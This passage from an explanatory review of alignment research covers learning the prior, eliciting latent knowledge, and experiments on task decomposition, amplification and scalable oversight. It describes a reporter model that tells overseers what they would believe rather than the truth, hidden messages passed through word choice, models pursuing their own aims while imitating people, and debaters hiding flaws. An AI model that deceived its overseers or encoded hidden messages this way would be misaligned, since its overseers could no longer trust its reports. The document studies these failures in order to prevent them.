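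Z would also need a form that lets it compete with a network. About a year after making the proposal, Christiano wrote that he had moved away from the idea of a vast text generated by a separate model, and now expected Z to have something like the structure of the ordinary network whose knowledge it was supposed to replace. Irving likewise thinks that Z will probably end up being the network's weights. Barnes had already suggested making Z a network with notes on what its parts do. People would then judge whether the notes and the connections made sense together. If a part labelled "snow" could activate the part labelled "husky" without any input from the parts for ears or fur, they would give that Z a low prior. People would not have to write down everything involved in recognising an ear, but the approach depends on the notes being true, because a snow detector labelled "husky detector"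 would fit D just as well.

Some readers objected that the scheme still relies on the strange priors of neural networks, which it was meant to avoid, because it uses one network to imitate human forecasts and other models to help people use a long Z. Christiano replies that a strange prior does little harm when a network is trained on a random sample of the cases it will handle. He would therefore train separate helper models on D and D*, or one model on both, but never train a model on D alone and then use it on D*. A model might still go wrong on a part of Z that is needed only for D*. But he expects the models that judge Z's plausibility to look up such parts during training too, since useless passages make Z less plausible.

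Random samples don't protect against rare failures. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions in training and 100,000 afterwards, and each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being disastrous. The model has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through training without a disaster and a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one later. Christiano agrees that sampling guarantees good behaviour only on average, and that designers would also have to search deliberately for the situations in which a model fails. But he argues that such a search is useless until people can recognise a bad answer, and Z* is supposed to give them the knowledge to do that. Rewarding a model for generalising as humans do doesn't ensure that it will, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* sees no strong argument that the scheme would stop a model from pursuing aims of its own while imitating people.

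### Eliciting latent knowledge

If Z has to resemble the network anyway, designers could skip the search for Z, train a network in the ordinary way and try to get it to report what it has learned. This last step is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Christiano later worked on at the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. In the standard example, a network called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show in a room that contains a diamond. A second network, the reporter, takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions about the room.

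Two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, would give the same answers on every question people can check. The direct translator answers with what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, while the human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there. Designers want a training method that produces the direct translator even if the human simulator is simpler and faster.

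In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for such methods. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won if it survived all the counterexamples known at the time. The centre then described a new counterexample to each main family of proposals.

One family of proposals assumed that the direct translator should be more useful to another AI, since it passes on real information about the room. The designers would reward the reporter if its answers helped a second model work out the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator could pass on the same information in code, for example through its choice of words. Even if the designers required short, consistent answers, it could still send its message by choosing among believable answers to questions people can't answer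 themselves, such as what is happening out of sight.

Another winning idea used continuity. For example, a thief might repeatedly put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long on each later attempt. By the tenth attempt, the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between frames. The world has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps if there were a way to tell when two situations were nearly the same. But the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump instead.

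Other prizewinners tried to limit what the reporter could see, or to compress the predictor's state so that it no longer showed what a person would believe. Demski won a prize for proposing to use the reporter to define experiments on the predictor. The designers would change the predictor's state just enough to alter the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the rest of the predictor's calculation, and see how the other answers changed.

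These counterexamples are worst cases. The Alignment Research Center treats a proposal as defeated once it can describe a plausible case where it fails, and it says that some of its replies to the winning proposals needed additional pessimistic assumptions. For instance, it isn't clear that a human simulator could always compress the predictor's state efficiently enough to beat a direct translator. The centre expects that in practice the best compression would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. A method that fails in theory might therefore work on many real networks, though the designers wouldn't know which ones.

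Even a perfect reporter would do less than learning the prior was meant to do. It would tell the engineer what the network believes about the embankment, but the network formed that belief with its own prior. If the network had learned from thirty years of ordinary floods that the embankment always holds, the reporter would accurately report that the network expects it to hold tonight. To decide whether to believe this, the engineer would also have to ask what the network had concluded from those floods and judge whether she would have concluded the same.

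## Experiments on decomposed and amplified judgement

IDA rests on three claims that researchers can test separately: hard questions can be split into parts that people or models can answer without seeing the whole, a model can learn from the combined answers, and a weak judge, with help, can supervise a stronger model. Most experiments have tested one or two of these claims and assumed the rest.

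### Learning from a program that splits questions

Christiano and colleagues used five artificial tasks to test whether a model can learn from decomposed answers. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and must find where a particular item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The others involve following a chain of definitions to find a variable's value, adding up a function's values over every input that fits a pattern, finding the shortest route through a network, and finding the label on a group of connected points.

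In training, a hand-written program split the questions and combined the answers, with no person involved. For example, to find an item's position after 13 shuffles, the program queries the model for the item's position after six, then for where an item in that position would be after six more, and looks up the result of one last shuffle. The lookups are always correct. Fully decomposing a question about 63 shuffles takes 63 lookups, as many as applying the shuffle 63 times, so the decomposition is useful only because it can train a model to answer in one step.

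The model started with small problems, and the difficulty rose whenever it could predict the combined answers with 85 per cent accuracy. It learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than when trained on correct answers. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question, but it called the question-splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples. People doing the program's job could perhaps manage thousands of examples, but not tens of millions.

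This is good evidence that a model can learn from a target that keeps changing, without seeing the correct answers to hard questions. But the program split each question in a way known to work. Christiano and colleagues say their results provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would do it.

### People who each see part of a problem

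Ought, a research organisation, looked for evidence on the first of these points. Its *Factored Cognition* describes an ideal much like HCH, in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes and, in the full version, 100 copies of its own. The real experiments had to use volunteers and paid participants instead of copies.

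*Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment, run from September to November 2018, in which people took turns working on programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes before passing notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The teams solved some of the puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

One participant remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything previous players had tried and gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle. The organiser thought the experiment provided little evidence about decomposition in general, because the difficulty might have come from the choice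 of puzzles, the teams or the software.

Unlike the people in HCH, relay players hand over the whole problem and never get an answer back. Each player also had only ten minutes. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that one puzzle would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him. If he needed five hours, a relay would need over 250 hours, or more than 1,500 players. He later said he would have been much more optimistic if each player had had 30 minutes.

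Ought (2020) then had people judge an argument in pieces, which tests both decomposition and supervision by people who know less. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations to undermine the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

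The judges made 2,722 estimates. For each way of presenting the argument, Ought looked for the method of combining estimates that accepted the most true claims while ensuring that more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims were true:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
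| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time. The quotations helped, but Ought says its data don't show whether adding subclaims made a real difference. Ought also chose the combining methods after seeing the estimates, which makes the results look better than they would on new claims. With two other methods, the figure of 69 per cent fell to 59 and 55 per cent.

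Every step had to pass, which helps explain why so many true claims failed. The arguments with subclaims averaged about four steps. If each step in a sound argument independently has an 80 per cent chance of passing, a four-step argument passes 41 per cent of the time, which is close to Ought's result of 10 in 24.

False claims sometimes got through because the judges couldn't see what evidence was missing. One expert claimed that a film was about a group of high-school activists, and quoted the reviewer calling them "rich kids angry at their parents". The reviewer was mocking immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college, but the clues were scattered through the review and the second expert couldn't fit them into a short quotation. Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that got through under one of its combining methods. Armstrong's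 agent has a similar problem when it doesn't know whether the pigeon in the road is the last of its species.

The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average leaned towards believing claims, including false ones. Ought suggested larger trees, better instructions and a wider range of evidence. A reader of *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* thought the findings weren't very conclusive and couldn't find any later ones. By 2022, Ought was publishing tools for dividing tasks among language models rather than among people.

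### Summarising whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), a team at OpenAI managed by Christiano and Jan Leike, came closer to amplification as Christiano had described it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for the model to read at once. A program cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left.

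At each level, people trained the model by writing summaries or choosing the better of two that it had written. The model's summaries from earlier levels let them do this without reading the book. Having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per training example.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15 per cent got a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. But on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. They contained much of the important information but often read like lists of events.

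Training on the upper levels of the tree was disappointing. A model trained only on the opening sections of books, and on the first summary that combined them, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. Skills learned near the bottom therefore carried over to the top, which is encouraging in one way. But the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason is that each new model writes slightly different summaries, so the inputs at higher levels no longer match those used in training. IDA would have the same difficulty whenever a new model replaced the old assistants.

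Mistakes also built up. Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than summaries of any of the separate parts. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model took it as a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues told people to judge each summary against the text the model had been given, not the original book, so a person judging the next level would see only a summary that mentions a proposal and would have no reason to object if the model repeated it.

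Summarizing the summaries lost information even when it introduced no errors. A separate model answered questions about the books and was scored on how much its wording overlapped with the correct answers. It scored 21.0 using the summaries from one level below the top and 18.5 using the final summary. Some themes may disappear much earlier. If a novel shows two people falling in love through dozens of small gestures, each gesture may be too minor to mention in the summary of its chapter. The same could happen to a clue that becomes important only at the end of a mystery.

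The experiment shows that people can use a model's work on small parts of a task to supervise its work on larger ones. It gives less evidence about whether people can decide how to split a task, because a program did all the splitting. Wu and colleagues also left out distillation, so they didn't train a model to go from a whole book to its summary in one step.

### Wentworth's case against decomposition

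Wentworth thinks anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people should have expected Ought's difficulties. He thinks people are bad at dividing intellectual work and that HCH resembles an infinitely large bureaucracy. A participant in the relay told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that players kept repeating one another's work. Eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the puzzle alone. This account is harsher than the organiser's, and Wentworth says his argument expresses his intuitions more than his considered view.

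He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but objects that IDA requires almost every problem to be divisible, and then almost every part of it to be divisible again. A flood plan might split into hydrology, engineering and evacuation, but that won't help if nobody can split up the hydrology. He also complains that some published successes came from choosing tasks that divide easily and fixing the method of division in advance. This fairly describes the algorithmic tasks, and the book summaries also used a fixed method.

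An engineer who agreed with Wentworth had worked in teams of about ten that could design better devices than any one member could, but only because the members explained things to one another until their knowledge overlapped heavily. The best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, which is hard to notice unless one person understands both. The engineer expected a project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

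Shah replied that designers would have to work out a good procedure for cooperation only once, because every copy of a model could follow it, while a company has to train each new worker. Wentworth found this persuasive, but said that if so much depends on it, researchers should make testing it on people a high priority. Shah also said that 100 rounds of amplification with two questions each would approximate an organisation of 2^100 agents, which could use strategies no human organisation has tried. Wentworth answered that organisations seem to work worse as they grow, and that he saw no reason to expect this to reverse at enormous sizes.

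Another reader thought Wentworth had underestimated ordinary organisations. Each additional worker may contribute less than the last, but groups still regularly do things that no individual could. Wentworth's examples are good evidence against assuming that every problem can be divided. They are weaker evidence against amplification, which requires only that several copies of the model do somewhat better than one. But that requirement has to hold in every round, and a relay that performs worse than one person doesn't meet it.

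### Weak judges and stronger models

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a type of experiment called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model that has more expertise than they do. They try to get the best results they can, and the researchers compare these results with a standard hidden from the participants, such as experts' answers. This tests whether people can make good use of a model's knowledge when they lack that knowledge themselves.

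Wentworth expects such experiments to be difficult because similar problems are common in business, and he doesn't think people have found a good general solution, despite having had strong financial reasons to do so for centuries. For example, a shop owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a lawyer would get a better contract.

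In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had participants work on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable language model. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and than they did without it. This shows that people can sometimes separate a model's good suggestions from its bad ones without any elaborate method. It doesn't refute Wentworth, since a person and a model can do better together than either does alone and still do worse than an expert.

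An assistant that makes ordinary mistakes is easier to work with than one rewarded in training for being convincing. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates were a harder test, because the dishonest side could hide flaws that its opponent couldn't find. Together, the two results suggest that supervision depends heavily on whether the stronger party is trying to mislead the weaker one.

Other researchers replace the human judge with a weak model, which makes experiments cheaper. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions many cases in which feedback from small, specialised models improved a strong language model. It also describes weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers fine-tune a strong model on a weaker model's labels and test whether it outperforms the weaker one. This can work because the strong model already learned relevant abilities in earlier training, so the labels need only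 indicate which of them to use.

*EnsemW2S* (2025) trains several weak models on data at a human level of difficulty, then merges their predictions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time to produce better training material for a strong model. The paper reports significant improvements, including on datasets that differ from the training data. This supports the claim that a model can learn from supervisors weaker than itself. The method doesn't test decomposition, because the weak models all work on the same question rather than on separate parts of it. It's also unclear how well the result applies to people, whose mistakes may be quite unlike those of a small model.

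*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measures how the chance of successful oversight changes with the abilities of the overseer and the stronger system it supervises. It treats oversight as a game between the two and gives each player an Elo score, as in chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds in the leader's favour. In this framework, a model's score in a particular game rises with its general ability, except when the model is too weak to play properly or already so good that more ability doesn't help.

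"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested its framework on a version of Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from piles. It then applied the framework to debate, the party game Mafia, a game about hidden backdoors in computer code, and Wargames. In each of these four games, it found a regular relationship between general ability and performance.

They also study a process that resembles IDA's induction. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps make each model easier to supervise but require more steps, which creates more chances to fail, so there can be a best number of steps.

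Suppose the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, and each point by which the opponent is stronger reduces that advantage by one. The target model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and the outcomes of the steps are independent.

| Steps | Increase in ability per step | Success of each step | Success of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
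| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 88% | 37% |

In this example two steps are best, and eight are worse than one. So even if IDA keeps the gap between the team and the new model small, each step also has to be very reliable. This can be measured in games because the rules determine who won. Nobody could calculate the engineer's success rate at judging flood plans this way without some other means of knowing which plans were good.

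None of these experiments tests prover-estimator debate, whose guarantee depends on training a suitable estimator. In a 2023 discussion, Leike, then at OpenAI, guessed that little work on debate had been published because language models couldn't yet do much more than write critiques. Christiano saw little sign that arguments with hidden flaws would be a practical problem for systems only modestly better than people. He said experiments had mostly run into more ordinary difficulties, and regretted that his work on decomposition with GPT-3 had been premature. Models have since improved greatly, which removes one reason for the lack of experiments and makes it more important to know whether hidden flaws are a problem in practice.

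### Models that delegate to copies of themselves

Many current language-model systems divide work in a way that resembles HCH. One copy of the model receives a request, writes instructions for several other copies, and combines their results. Those copies may delegate in turn. In 2022, Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer, a programming library for building such systems.

Breaking a task into steps doesn't always make each step easy enough for a model. EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* describes an experiment in which a language model worked on nested arithmetic expressions. Answering directly, the model got only about 15 per cent of the simplest expressions right. It made more mistakes as the nesting became deeper, and the final answer was valid only if every step was right. EleutherAI took the increase in mistakes as a sign that the individual steps had become too complex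 for the model.

MAKER completed a million steps without an error, which shows that a long chain can work when votes and fixed rules catch the mistakes. This suggests that the number of steps matters less than how reliably the system can do and check each one. Many software tasks allow such checks because another copy of the model can run the code, but the engineer can only test an answer about the embankment by opening the gates.

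If a team of copies succeeds, that is also weak evidence for decomposition unless researchers compare the team with one copy given the same total computing time. The team may have done better only because it made more attempts or thought for longer. The relay experiment at least had a similar comparison, between relay teams and one person working alone.

Even a very successful system of this kind isn't HCH, because its answers come from a model trained on large amounts of text and many people's ratings rather than from one person's judgement. If one copy decides that a flooded cellar counts as much as a threatened life, that may not be a decision the engineer, or anyone else, would have made. She might approve the final plan without knowing the copy had made it.

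Researchers could measure this gap by picking steps at random from the model's work, showing the engineer the same question and the same answers from the steps below, and asking what she would have returned. If she disagreed with 2 per cent of the answers, a tree of 1,111 steps would contain about 22 answers she wouldn't have given. She would then have to find out whether any of them affected the plan. The check would show how closely the system followed her judgement, but only on steps she was competent to judge.

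### The experiments that are still missing

None of these experiments runs the full IDA loop with real human judgement on open-ended questions. Christiano and colleagues repeated amplification and distillation, but used a program in place of the person. Ought used people but didn't train a model on their answers. In the book-summarising project, people judged a model's work with the model's help over many rounds of training, which came closest to the full loop. To complete it, people would have to choose how to split the questions, and a new model would have to learn to give the whole team's answer in one step.

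None of these experiments compares a learned human prior with a standard network under distribution shift. The work on learning the prior consists of proposals and theoretical arguments. Barnes's husky example would make a manageable first test. Researchers could train an ordinary network on the snowy pictures, have people help choose a written rule from the same pictures, and test both on huskies on grass. Success would show that the method can work when a person can read the whole rule, but not that it would work when Z is far too long for a person to read.
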